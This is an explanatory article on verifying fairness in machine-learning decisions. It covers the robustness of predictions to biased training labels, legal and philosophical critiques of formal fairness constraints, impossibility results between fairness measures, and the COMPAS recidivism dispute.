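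The researchers' tool, Antidote-P, computes these intervals without listing the datasets. If a branch of the tree contains n people, c of whom were hired, and up to l others may have been wrongly rejected, the proportion hired lies between c/n and (c + l)/n. The tool must also allow for the tree splitting in a different place. The training program scores each split by adding 2np(1 − p) for its two branches, where p is the proportion hired, and chooses the split with the lowest total. For the recorded data, a split at 3 scores 0 + 2 × 5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6. Antidote-P computes an interval for each split's total, keeps every split that could have the lowest total, and follows the new applicant through all of them. If they all lead to the same label, the prediction is robust.

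The method is sound but incomplete. In the example, the interval for low scores allows a wrongful rejection at 1, and the interval for high scores allows one at 8, although the bias model permits only one of the two. This looseness doesn't prevent a proof here, but it can in a larger tree. The result is then inconclusive, and the tool doesn't return a dataset that would change the decision.

### How many decisions survive

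Meyer and colleagues tested Antidote-P on trees with one or two levels of splits. The table shows the percentage of people in the test data whose predictions Antidote-P certified when some of the training labels might be wrong.

| Training data | Labels that may be wrong | 0.1% wrong | 0.2% wrong | 0.4% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use, 1,262 records | anyone's | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
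| COMPAS, 4,629 records | anyone's | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS | Black people recorded as reoffending | 81.9 | 71.5 | 50.5 | 24.2 |
| Adult, 32,561 records | anyone's | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | out of memory |
| Adult | women recorded as low earners | 97.0 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 25.8 |

Targeting raises the rates because it leaves fewer datasets to consider. The COMPAS rates are low because the best split only weakly separates people who reoffended from those who didn't, so changing a few labels can change a prediction.

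The rates also differ between groups. With 0.4% of the COMPAS labels in doubt, or about 18 people, the tool certified 50.4% of predictions for White women, 38.8% of those for White men and none of those for Black people. Meyer and colleagues changed labels at random and retrained the model to check whether loose intervals caused the difference. Retraining changed more predictions for Black people, which suggests that the difference comes from the data.

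Linear models allow an exact answer. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, use the fact that a linear model's score for a new person is a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ zᵢyᵢ. The weights depend on everyone's attributes but not on the labels. Suppose five past applicants have weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The lender approved the first, second and fourth (y = 1) and refused the others (y = −1). The new applicant's score is 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.40, and a score above zero means approval. If the first label was wrong, the score falls by 0.60 to −0.20, so the approval depends on a single past decision. But if the only possible errors are wrongful refusals, correcting them can only raise this score, so the approval is robust.

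The effects of separate labels add up, so a program that changes the labels with the largest effects first will always find the worst case. Meyer and colleagues applied this method to income data from Wisconsin and to US mortgage decisions. If 1% of the training labels could be wrong, 49.3% of the income predictions and 38.7% of the mortgage predictions could change. These figures are exact, so they are not inflated by approximation in the method.

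*Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) extended the approach to nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new person the most common label among the K most similar training records. If six of a person's seven neighbours were approved, two wrong labels would still leave a majority of four to three, but a third would overturn it. Wrong labels can also change K, because the training program picks the value that best predicts the labels it has. The verifier therefore computes every value of K that the program might have picked and checks each one.

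On COMPAS, the method certified 95% of predictions when up to ten of 10,500 labels could be wrong. The rate fell to 62.4% when the prediction also had to stay the same after a change of race, and to 56.4% when small differences in numerical attributes were allowed too. The method misses some robust predictions. On a dataset of 649 students with one possibly wrong label, it certified 60% of predictions, while testing every possible label error showed that 70.8% were robust.

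With both race and sex protected, the strictest of these checks certified all the White women in the COMPAS test data but only 52.2% of the non-White men. Li and colleagues suggest that part of this gap may be technical. A small group's records are spread further apart, so a slight change to one person's attributes is less likely to change their nearest neighbours. A high certification rate may therefore reflect sparse data rather than better treatment.

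### Neural networks

Proofs are harder for neural networks because training consists of many small adjustments, and each depends on the labels and on the adjustments before it. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the values that each weight could take after each step, given the permitted changes to the data. The bounds are sound but can grow too wide to prove anything. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can happen within a few training steps.

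Their own method is exact for infinitely wide networks but only approximate for networks of ordinary width. With suitable training settings, the output of an infinitely wide network is again a weighted sum of the training labels, so changing the most influential labels first finds the worst case. On a standard set of photographs, the method still certified some predictions when 1,000 labels, or 2% of the training data, could be wrong. Both papers are about attackers who tamper with data, not about discrimination.

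A developer can also get proofs for ordinary networks by training them differently. The developer divides the records into separate parts without looking at the labels, trains one network on each part, and takes a majority vote of their decisions. A wrong label can affect only one vote. If nine of eleven networks vote to approve an applicant, three wrong labels leave at least a six-to-five majority for approval. But each network learns from only a fraction of the data.

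In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) abandoned proof and searched for violations instead. Two of them had earlier built FairQuant. A counterfactual dataset is a copy of the training data with a few labels changed so that a network trained on it gives a particular person a different prediction. Such a dataset is a counterexample to the claim that the prediction is robust.

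The search concentrates on people whose prediction doesn't change with their protected attribute, and who would therefore pass an individual fairness check. It changes labels only for training records that resemble the person in protected group and outcome. It ranks these records by two estimates of their influence:

- The first estimate fits a linear model to the same data and uses the size of each label's weight, as in the lending example above.
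- The second runs the person and each training record through the network and compares which neurons are active. Records that activate the same neurons get a higher rank.

The program averages the two scores, changes the top-ranked label, retrains the network and checks whether the prediction for the person has changed. If it hasn't, the program tries other highly ranked labels, or several at once, until it reaches a limit. Kim and colleagues compared this with changing labels at random, using the same number of attempts.

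| Dataset | People tested | Most labels changed | Predictions changed, ranked search | Predictions changed, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 10 | 1 of 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 121 | 1 of 389 | 20 | 13 |
| German Credit | 182 | 1 of 600 | 38 | 17 |
| COMPAS | 200 | 4 of 3,702 | 27 | 10 |
| Credit card default | 200 | 18 of 18,000 | 18 | 5 |
| Bank Marketing | 200 | 19 of 18,292 | 24 | 9 |
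| Adult | 200 | 28 of 27,132 | 44 | 15 |

In all, the ranked search changed the predictions of 174 of the 1,113 people. On German Credit, a single label was enough to change the prediction for about a fifth of the applicants. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of at most 32 neurons, but a search on Adult still took more than three minutes per person, nearly all of it spent on retraining.

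When the search succeeds, retraining the network confirms that the prediction depended on the changed labels, but a failed search does not rule out that another combination of labels would have worked. On the three smallest datasets, Kim and colleagues could try every permitted label change one at a time, and found that the search had missed four of the 24 students whose predictions could change. This exhaustive check proved that no single permitted change would alter the prediction for the other 97 students. The larger datasets have far too many combinations to check this way, so there is no such proof for the 156 people in the Adult test whose predictions never changed.

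The researchers fixed the random choices made during training, so that only the labels could cause a difference. Even a successful search therefore needs careful interpretation, because retraining with other random choices might also change a prediction that is close to the threshold. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) studies this wider instability by training thousands of decision trees with different settings, random seeds and samples of the data.

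### Contradictions in the records

These methods all assume that some labels may be wrong. *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) instead tests the dataset itself for signs of discrimination. The test searches for two records that match on every unprotected attribute, differ on a protected one, and have different labels. A program can do this quickly by grouping records with identical unprotected attributes and flagging the dataset if any group contains more than one label and more than one protected value.

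If the test flags a dataset, no model can reproduce all of its labels and also satisfy the strict form of individual fairness. For example, if a dataset contains an approved man and a refused woman who are otherwise identical, a model that reproduces both decisions must treat them differently. Ignatiev and colleagues' test flagged COMPAS and Adult, but not German Credit or a dataset of 118 firefighters from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about a promotion exam.

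The test is easy to defeat. If a bank's records include account numbers, no two customers match, so the dataset passes even if the bank discriminated. Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and prove that no test can avoid it while meeting their other conditions, one of which is that two records must be enough to show bias. The same problem weakens the result for German Credit, since few of its 1,000 applicants are likely to match on so many attributes. In the firefighters' case, the test takes the exam results as given, although the dispute was about the exam.

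A flag is also weak evidence of discrimination. Suppose two men and a woman have identical applications, and a lender approves the woman and one of the men. The test flags the dataset because the refused man and the approved woman differ only in sex, but the lender may be inconsistent. In the Adult dataset, the labels are people's incomes, and two people with the same age, education and occupation can earn different amounts for reasons the data don't record.

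*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) describes a looser comparison that doesn't need exact matches. An analyst compares the decisions for two groups of people who resemble a complainant, one from the complainant's protected group and one from outside it. In the paper's own version, the outside group instead resembles an estimate of what the complainant's record would have been with a different protected attribute.

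### Who chooses the bias model?

The main objection to this view is that someone has to decide how the data may be wrong, and the answer depends on that decision. In Meyer and colleagues' COMPAS experiment, one bias model assumed that police had recorded too many Black people as reoffending. When it allowed 1.1% of labels to be wrong, Antidote-P certified 32.9% of predictions for White people and none for Black people. Under another model, which assumed that police had recorded too few White people as reoffending, the gap between the groups almost disappeared, and Black men had the highest certification rate of all. Both assumptions describe unequal policing, and we can't tell from the dataset which is right.

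The 2023 paper found the same with income data. When 12% of all labels could be wrong, no prediction was robust. When the only possible error was wrongly recording Black people as low earners, more than 95% of predictions were robust, mainly because fewer than 2% of the records belonged to Black people. Meyer and colleagues accept that there is no single right bias model and recommend choosing one with the help of subject experts.

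A developer can base the choice on evidence by having assessors reassess a sample of past cases, such as old job applications. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes a way to write assumptions about bias as a small logic program. The program's probabilities can come from expert knowledge or from records that have both a biased and an unbiased label. The program can also describe biased inputs, such as using days worked in the past three years to measure job stability, which counts against women who took maternity leave. But as Isley and colleagues point out, correct labels are often very hard to obtain or don't exist. For example, police records can't be corrected to include offences that police never discovered.

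These methods can also handle only a small amount of bias. Suppose a company has 10,000 past applications, 4,000 of them from women, and managers wrongly rejected one woman in ten. Then 400 labels, or 4% of the data, are wrong. In the 2023 experiments, only about 5% of income and mortgage predictions were robust at that level when anyone's label could be wrong. The proofs are therefore better suited to scattered errors than to widespread prejudice, unless the analyst can limit the possible errors to a small group.

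A sensitive prediction also does not show that any label was biased. A model that learns from its data must change some predictions when enough labels change, and only models that ignore the labels avoid this. For example, a company could make every decision robust by rejecting everyone.

A robust prediction can also be unjust. Suppose a nearest-neighbour model looks at the 25 records most similar to a new applicant's, and all 25 belong to women whom managers unjustly rejected. If the bias model allows ten wrong labels, 15 rejections remain, which is still a majority, so a verifier could certify the new applicant's rejection. The more uniform the prejudice in the records, the easier it is to certify the decisions that result from it. Meyer and colleagues warn that their 2021 tool certifies only that a prediction is stable, and that a certified prediction may be wrong under every dataset the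 bias model allows.

Developers can still use sensitive predictions to decide which training data to check. A counterfactual dataset identifies past cases on which a decision depended, and someone can reopen those files. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) tests a related method for finding the training records that contributed most to a model's mistakes. The method detected labels that the researchers had deliberately changed in sets of handwritten digits and chest X-rays. In real data, a person would have to judge whether each suspect label was wrong.

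In their 2023 paper, Meyer and colleagues also suggest sending sensitive cases to a human, or giving the person the most favourable result that any of the possible datasets would produce. The second option is hard to apply when the model allocates something scarce, such as a limited number of loans. If half the applicants have predictions that differ across the possible datasets, the lender can't approve them all.

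## The view that no fixed constraint captures discrimination

A solver checks whether a model satisfies a constraint, but not whether the constraint describes discrimination correctly. If it doesn't, a correct proof can certify a discriminatory model, and a valid counterexample can count against a fair one. Critics from law, sociology, philosophy and computer science think that any constraint fixed in advance can fail in this way. In their view, whether a decision discriminates depends on what group membership means in a particular society and on how an institution uses the decision.

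### Changing only the race entry

The strict form of individual fairness compares two applicants who match on everything except an attribute such as race. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects this comparison as a way of detecting discrimination. Social scientists make a similar comparison in audit studies, which present decision-makers with candidates who have identical credentials but different signs of race. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that researchers can swap these signs but disputes the usual account of what the swaps measure.

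On that account, race is a trait that a person has alongside an address and a school record. Kohler-Hausmann argues instead that slavery, segregation, immigration law and unequal access to housing and jobs created racial categories and gave them their meaning. Suppose housing discrimination kept a Black applicant's family in a district with poor schools. Changing the race entry to white alters one sign of race but keeps many of its consequences, such as the address and grades, even though the same family, if white, would probably have lived elsewhere.

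Kohler-Hausmann also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", meaning that the word both describes an act and judges it, as "cruel" does. A causal link between race and a decision is therefore not enough to establish discrimination. One also needs an account of what the racial categories mean and a moral theory of what is fair in that setting.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops the objection using graduate admissions at Berkeley. In the 1970s, Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Rates within departments were about equal, and the overall gap arose because more women applied to the competitive departments. A common causal analysis draws a direct arrow from sex to admission and an indirect path through choice of department, and treats only the direct arrow as discrimination. This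 assumes modularity, which means that one could change any arrow without changing the others.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that some of these supposed effects of sex are part of what sex means as a social category. They compare it to being Catholic. In a modular diagram, "Catholic" would remain the same category, with the same effects on everything else, even if every Catholic gave up Sunday Mass and went to a synagogue on Saturdays. They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. Rejecting them is irrational and unkind, but it differs from sex discrimination because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. The patterns left out of the causal analysis, such as who gets encouraged to study mathematics, are thus part of what makes the direct arrow objectionable.

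Verifiers have a partial answer, because their task is simpler than a social scientist's. They can change the race entry in a trained model's input without a theory of race, and if the decision changes, the model uses that entry. The test also covers an effect Kohler-Hausmann emphasises, that signs of race alter how people interpret other traits. If a model has learned to give a prior arrest more weight when the defendant is Black, changing the race entry can reveal this.

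Even if this criticism is right, a counterexample is still evidence of how a model works. The criticism is a stronger objection to the claim that a proof rules out racial discrimination, because the proof holds schooling, address and income fixed, and much of that discrimination operates through them.

### Letting the rest of the record change

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, keep the question of what would have happened to a person of another race, but allow the rest of the record to change too. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded attributes, and U the unrecorded background factors that A does not influence. Ŷ_a′(U) is the prediction the person would get if A were a′ and everything that depends on A changed accordingly. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every prediction y and every possible a′,

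P(Ŷ_a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Their simplest example concerns car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The causal diagram is:

race → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents

To put numbers on this, suppose a driver's taste for red is X = 2A + U, where A is 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else, and U is aggressiveness. Accident risk depends only on U. For a driver with A = 1 and X = 5, the calculation has three steps:

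1. Infer the background factor from the record: U = 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Set A to 0.
3. Recompute the record, which gives X = 3, and compare the two prices.

The table applies this test and the strict one to two pricing rules.

| Pricing rule | Actual price | Race entry changed, X fixed | Race changed, X recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 × X | $500 | $500 | $300 |
| $100 × (X − 2A) | $300 | $500 | $300 |

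The first rule satisfies the strict form even though it charges this driver $200 more than an equally aggressive driver from outside the group, while the second rule charges them the same but violates it. Kusner and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models with this diagram, a predictor fitted to X alone is unfair and one fitted to both X and A is fair. A counterexample to the strict form therefore shows that a model uses race, but the model may be using it to correct a distortion.

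A verifier could also check counterfactual fairness. If the causal model consists of exact equations, the solver's formula still contains two copies of the predictor, but the condition linking them changes from x′ = x to x′ = x − 2. It is difficult to know that 2 is the right number. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable generally can't show which set is correct. They recommend treating a causal model as provisional.

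In their main experiment, the researchers predicted first-year grades for 21,790 American law students. They judged that race and sex had affected both the entrance test and earlier grades, so no recorded input was safe to use directly. One of their fair models assumed that a hidden variable called "knowledge" lay behind all the scores, and the other used the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. The loss of accuracy was modest, with typical errors of 0.929 and 0.918 respectively, against 0.894 for a model that simply left out race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything. But the researchers tested for unfairness by assuming that their own causal model was true, so the experiment could not show whether it was.

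Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat "changing a person's race" as shorthand for several more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. Randomising the names on job applications, for example, changes how employers perceive an applicant's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this focus on perception as the predominant view among causal researchers, and question whether the effect of perceived race is the same thing as discrimination. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) continues the work on a causal answer, using a technique that relates a coarse category to the more detailed features beneath it.

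The modularity objection applies more to the causal equations than to the model under test. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can change a single person's record, as one can imagine a Catholic who skips Mass, but they doubt the general claims about society that an analyst needs to work out what else in the record would have been different. A proof of counterfactual fairness depends on those claims, just as a proof about approval rates depends on its population model.

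### Which paths are unfair?

Counterfactual fairness forbids every effect of a protected attribute, including some that many people accept. Kusner and colleagues therefore offer a version that forbids only some causal paths. The analyst lists the unfair paths from the protected attribute, and any attribute on none of those paths keeps its actual value. For example, a lender might accept the path from race through income to a loan decision, because income affects repayment, but forbid the path through postcode. In the solver's formula, income would then be the same in both copies, and postcode would differ.

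On this view, the strict form of individual fairness is the special case that forbids only the direct path from race to the decision and accepts every effect of race that passes through another attribute. A developer who chooses it to stay neutral has therefore already accepted the effects of race that pass through postcode, schooling and income.

Critics reply that the whole dispute is over which paths are legitimate. Kusner and colleagues judge Berkeley's lower admission rate for women acceptable if applicants had control over their choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider the association of mathematics with men to be the very problem fairness research should address. Both sides could accept the same diagram and every number in it and still disagree about which paths are legitimate. Phenomenal World (2019) likewise notes that the method keeps the effects carried along paths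 "deemed" fair.

This reply still holds, because a causal model can show how much of a gap passes through choice of department but not whether the university should be held responsible for that part. The lender's list has the same weakness, since it accepts income as a factor and discrimination by employers may have lowered some applicants' incomes. But the list makes the disagreement specific, because a critic can point to the path through income and ask the lender to defend it.

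### Who decides which people are similar?

The general definition of individual fairness needs a measure of how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues wanted this measure to be public and open to continual revision, and expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. Where nobody knows how similar two people are, society would agree on the best available approximation. They said that justifying the availability of such a measure was one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

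In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) argues that nobody can construct a similarity measure without first deciding what is fair. Suppose two universities train admissions models on their own past decisions. The first has favoured white applicants. The second has added points to Black applicants' test scores because the test may be biased and these applicants have less access to preparation. Under this policy, a Black applicant with a score of 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each model treats similar people similarly under some measure. Only a moral judgement can decide between the two measures, and the definition of individual fairness doesn't supply one.

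Fleisher notes that the strict form rules out the second university's policy along with the first.

Some researchers try to learn the measure by asking many people to judge pairs of applicants. Averaging their answers removes random mistakes but, as Fleisher points out, not a bias that most of the judges share. A company that writes its own measure has more freedom. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) proves that individual fairness can be manipulated when a model predicts scores, and argues that some choices of features and measure make it a very weak requirement.

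Fleisher's most technical argument concerns values that have no common scale. Bridget and Claire have the same grades, and both scored 1300 on a test. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't choose between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, but the committee still can't choose. Fleisher measures each applicant's distance from an ideal applicant. Because the committee can't choose in either case, Bridget must be as far from the ideal as Claire was before the retake and as Claire is after it. But the retake brought Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of distances satisfies all three conditions.

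The argument assumes that being unable to choose between two people means placing them at the same distance from the ideal. A similarity measure need not rank people this way. It could place Bridget 0.05 from both versions of Claire, and the two versions 0.02 apart. These distances would only limit how much their chances of admission may differ. The relaxed form that verifiers use needs only a yes or no on whether two people count as similar. Incommensurable values may make it hard to agree on that answer, but the constraint can still be written.

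Fleisher's central point holds against treating individual fairness as the definition of fairness, because a system that rejects every applicant satisfies it, and so does one that raises everybody's risk score for no reason. Fleisher still regards clear violations as evidence of unfairness and recommends the method as one tool among several. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence. The pair of applicants that a solver returns is such evidence.

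### The institution around the model

In most American jurisdictions that use models to predict reoffending, a judge sees the score as a recommendation and then decides whether to jail the defendant. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness is a property of the whole system, including the judge, so a guarantee about the model alone may not hold for the people it affects.

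Suppose a verifier proves that a tool recommends detention for 30% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants. Judges release a third of the white defendants whom the tool would detain, and follow its advice for everyone else. The courts then detain 30% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants, although the proof about the tool is still correct.

An analyst can include judges' decisions in the check. If records show that judges depart from the recommendation for at most 5% of each group, each detention rate must lie between 25% and 35%. This guarantee is weaker, but it covers what happens to defendants. Selbst and colleagues similarly recommend that designers draw the system's boundary around at least one social element as well as the technical ones, and make clear which parts a fairness guarantee covers.

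Other parts of their criticism are harder to accommodate. Judges may come to rely on the scores after seeing them every day, or may resist them as an intrusion, so the 5% limit might not last. A constraint that suits one setting may also be wrong in another. In hiring, wrongly screening out a good applicant ends that person's chance, while letting a weak one through wastes an interview, but in a bail decision, wrongly flagging a defendant as high risk keeps that person in jail.

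A tool can change an institution's goals. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven reasons for punishing people, including deterrence and rehabilitation. A risk score measures only the danger of releasing someone, so judges who use it at sentencing may start to give that danger more weight. No constraint on the score would reveal this shift, and checking a finished model cannot show whether the court should have used one at all.

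Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that even a perfectly accurate tool could be unjust. Suppose 40 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 white defendants would reoffend, and the tool identifies exactly those people. It passes every test that compares error rates, but courts that detain everyone it flags will jail twice as many Black defendants as white defendants. Green attributes the difference in reoffending, beyond any bias in arrest records, to past and present discrimination. Detention then takes away people's freedom, makes a conviction more likely and reduces their chances of work. Using the tool this way in effect punishes Black communities for conditions that others imposed on them.

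Some constraints would flag this tool. It recommends release for 60% of Black defendants and 80% of white defendants, a ratio of 0.75, which fails demographic parity at the usual threshold of 0.8. But raising the ratio without changing anything else would require the court to release people it expects to reoffend or jail people it expects not to. Neither change would address the causes of the difference or the harm of detention. Green recommends reducing the inequalities that lead to higher risk and making the consequences of a high score less severe, for example by relying less on detention.

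A court could pursue both of these reforms and still verify its model. Some proponents of formal fairness accept that their methods are limited. Kusner and colleagues, for instance, acknowledge that fair lending can't stop customers from avoiding businesses owned by women. Green goes further and argues that introducing risk tools legitimises detention and hinders alternatives to it. The example of the perfect tool shows that a proof could make an unjust policy look fair, but how often this happens is an empirical question.

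### Making the value judgement explicit

Defenders of formal constraints reply to these critics that someone has to make these value judgements anyway, and that people can dispute a judgement more easily once it is written down. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) recommends causal models because they make the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness explicit. Green quotes a similar claim by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, that algorithms "force us to make more explicit judgments about underlying principles". An admissions committee can turn people away for years without stating whether choice of department excuses a gap between men and women, but an analyst has to state this before using a solver to verify path-specific fairness.

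The reply is especially strong for verification because the constraint is separate from both the model and the solver. An analyst can rewrite the constraint when opinion changes and check the same model again, and two groups who disagree can each submit their own version. This addresses the warning by Selbst and colleagues that putting a contested idea into code fixes it in place. The solver can work with any constraint expressed in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, together with stated assumptions about the training data or the population, but it cannot check a principle such as "Courts should not detain people for crimes they have yet to commit."

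But a constraint written as a formula in a lender's files is explicit only to the few people who can see and understand it. Selbst and colleagues observe that the people subject to a technology often have little say in its design, and that computer scientists can become "accidental kingmakers" by choosing whose idea of fairness to formalise. They also fear that designers will assume a system is fair once it satisfies a mathematical definition. Verification could strengthen that assumption, because a proof of fairness sounds more final than a test.

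Technical convenience also influences the choice, and the strict form is convenient because it needs neither a similarity measure nor a causal model. *I think this is fair* (2025) found that the people affected by such systems may want something else. Stakeholders in the study assessed a model by pairing its features with fairness metrics, which they chose from eight options or defined themselves. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, their own definition 28 times and equal opportunity 20 times. AI experts, by contrast, often choose measures that are easier to implement, such as demographic parity.

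At least 20 participants used more than one metric, and 10 of them used three. One participant wanted equal treatment for a particular feature, and another comment called for foreigners to succeed at the same rate as natives. These answers support the critics' claim that the right constraint depends on context. They also show that people without technical training can say which constraint they want and where it should apply. A verifier can check a different constraint for each feature, but a useful model that satisfies them all may not exist.

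## Whether the constraints can all hold at once

A lender sorts its applicants by credit score into a low, a middle and a high band. In group A, 20% of applicants are in the low band, 20% in the middle and 60% in the high one. In group B, the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. The lender wants a rule for granting loans that meets one constraint from each of the first three views:

- two applicants in the same band get the same decision, whatever their group;
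- moving to a higher band never turns an approval into a refusal;
- group B's approval rate is at least 0.8 times group A's.

| Who gets a loan | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Constraint broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High band | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | ratio |
| Middle and high bands | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | ratio |
| Middle band only | 20% | 20% | 1 | monotonicity |
| High band in A, middle and high in B | 60% | 50% | 0.83 | same decision for both groups |
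| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 1 | none |

A rule must approve or reject each of six cases, one for each band in each group, so there are 64 possible rules. The first constraint leaves eight, because both groups must share one list of approved bands. Monotonicity leaves four of those: approve nobody, the high band, the top two bands, or everyone. Approving only the high band or only the top two bands fails the ratio constraint. The only rule that approves anyone and meets all three constraints is therefore to approve everyone, which makes no use of credit scores.

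A lottery could partly resolve the conflict. The lender could approve everyone in the top two bands and a random 42% of the low band. The approval rates would be 88% and 71%, which just meets the ratio, and an applicant's chances would depend only on their band. But the lender would make many loans to people with low scores, and two identical applicants could get different decisions.

### Conflicts between group constraints

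Some constraints on groups also conflict with each other. A model that flags defendants as likely to reoffend has four rates in each group. The base rate, p, is the share of people who reoffend, and the precision is the share of flagged people who do. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the model misses, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of other people whom it flags. As Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out, these rates obey an identity:

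FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and a model has a precision of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both. In the first group, the model flags 400 of the 500 reoffenders. For its precision to be 0.8, it must also flag 100 of the other 500 people, so its FPR is 0.2. In the second group, it flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders and 40 of the other 800 people, so its FPR is 0.05. A person who would not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. Raising the second group's FPR to 0.2 would remove that difference but lower the precision in that group to 0.5.

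Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. Their first condition is calibration, which means, for example, that among people in either group with a score of 30%, 30% reoffend. The other two are that reoffenders have the same average score, y, in both groups, and that everyone else has the same average score, x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p, so p = py + (1 − p)x. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, this gives x = 1 − y for one group and x = (1 − y)/4 for the other. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. In general, the three conditions are compatible only when prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

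Equal selection rates and equal error rates conflict too. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, use the example of a bank that preselects mortgage applicants. A third of the experienced workers who apply would repay on time, but only a tenth of the young ones would. If the bank preselects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, both groups have equal selection rates and equal error rates, but the selection is no more accurate than a lottery. A more useful model that selected 80% of those who would repay and 20% of the rest would select 40% of the experienced workers and 26% of the young ones, a ratio of 0.65. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking base rates before requiring equal selection rates.

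*Maximal Fairness* (2023) identifies which of seven group fairness measures a model can satisfy at the same time when it makes yes-or-no decisions about two groups. It finds twelve combinations to which no further measure can be added, and none contains more than three.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results became prominent because of COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. The rates below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, where medium and high scores count as flags.

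| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the tool's developer, rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica* and argued that the right test was precision, which was similar for both groups.

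Most of the measured gap in false-positive rates follows from the groups' different base rates. By Chouldechova's identity, if both groups had the tool's overall precision of 61% and overall false-negative rate of 37%, their false-positive rates would still be about 42% and 26%. The same would be true of any tool with that precision and false-negative rate in both groups.

The base rates are doubtful. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a data-processing error raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also affected the precision figures but had little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so it does not explain ProPublica's main finding. Uneven policing may account for part of the difference in base rates between groups.

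### Why withholding race settles so little

The strict form of individual fairness seems the easiest constraint to combine with others, because a developer can satisfy it by leaving the protected attribute out of the model's inputs. If race is not an input, both copies of the model in the solver's formula receive identical numbers, so the solver returns *unsat* whatever the weights are. The proof therefore gives no information about what the model has learned.

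Other inputs can still produce the disparity. Suppose 90% of group B and 10% of group A live in one district, and a lender refuses everyone who lives there and approves everyone else. The lender approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B, yet its rule passes the strict test. College rank had the same effect in FairSquare's hiring example. Kleinberg and colleagues point out an extreme case, where no two people from different groups have the same inputs. The inputs then reveal everyone's group, and the strict test has no real pair of people to compare.

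Removing every proxy is not a general solution. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, consider inputs transformed to have the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome. Any model built on these inputs would have equal selection and error rates across the two groups. But Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' base rates differ, such inputs carry no information about the outcome.

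An analyst can use a verifier to test for a suspected proxy by changing the formula. Dropping the condition that both applicants live in the same district tests whether race and district together can change the decision. A *sat* answer shows that they can, but not whether the lender has a good reason for using the district. The analyst also has to identify the proxy, because the link between district and race is a fact about the population that a solver cannot find in the model's weights.

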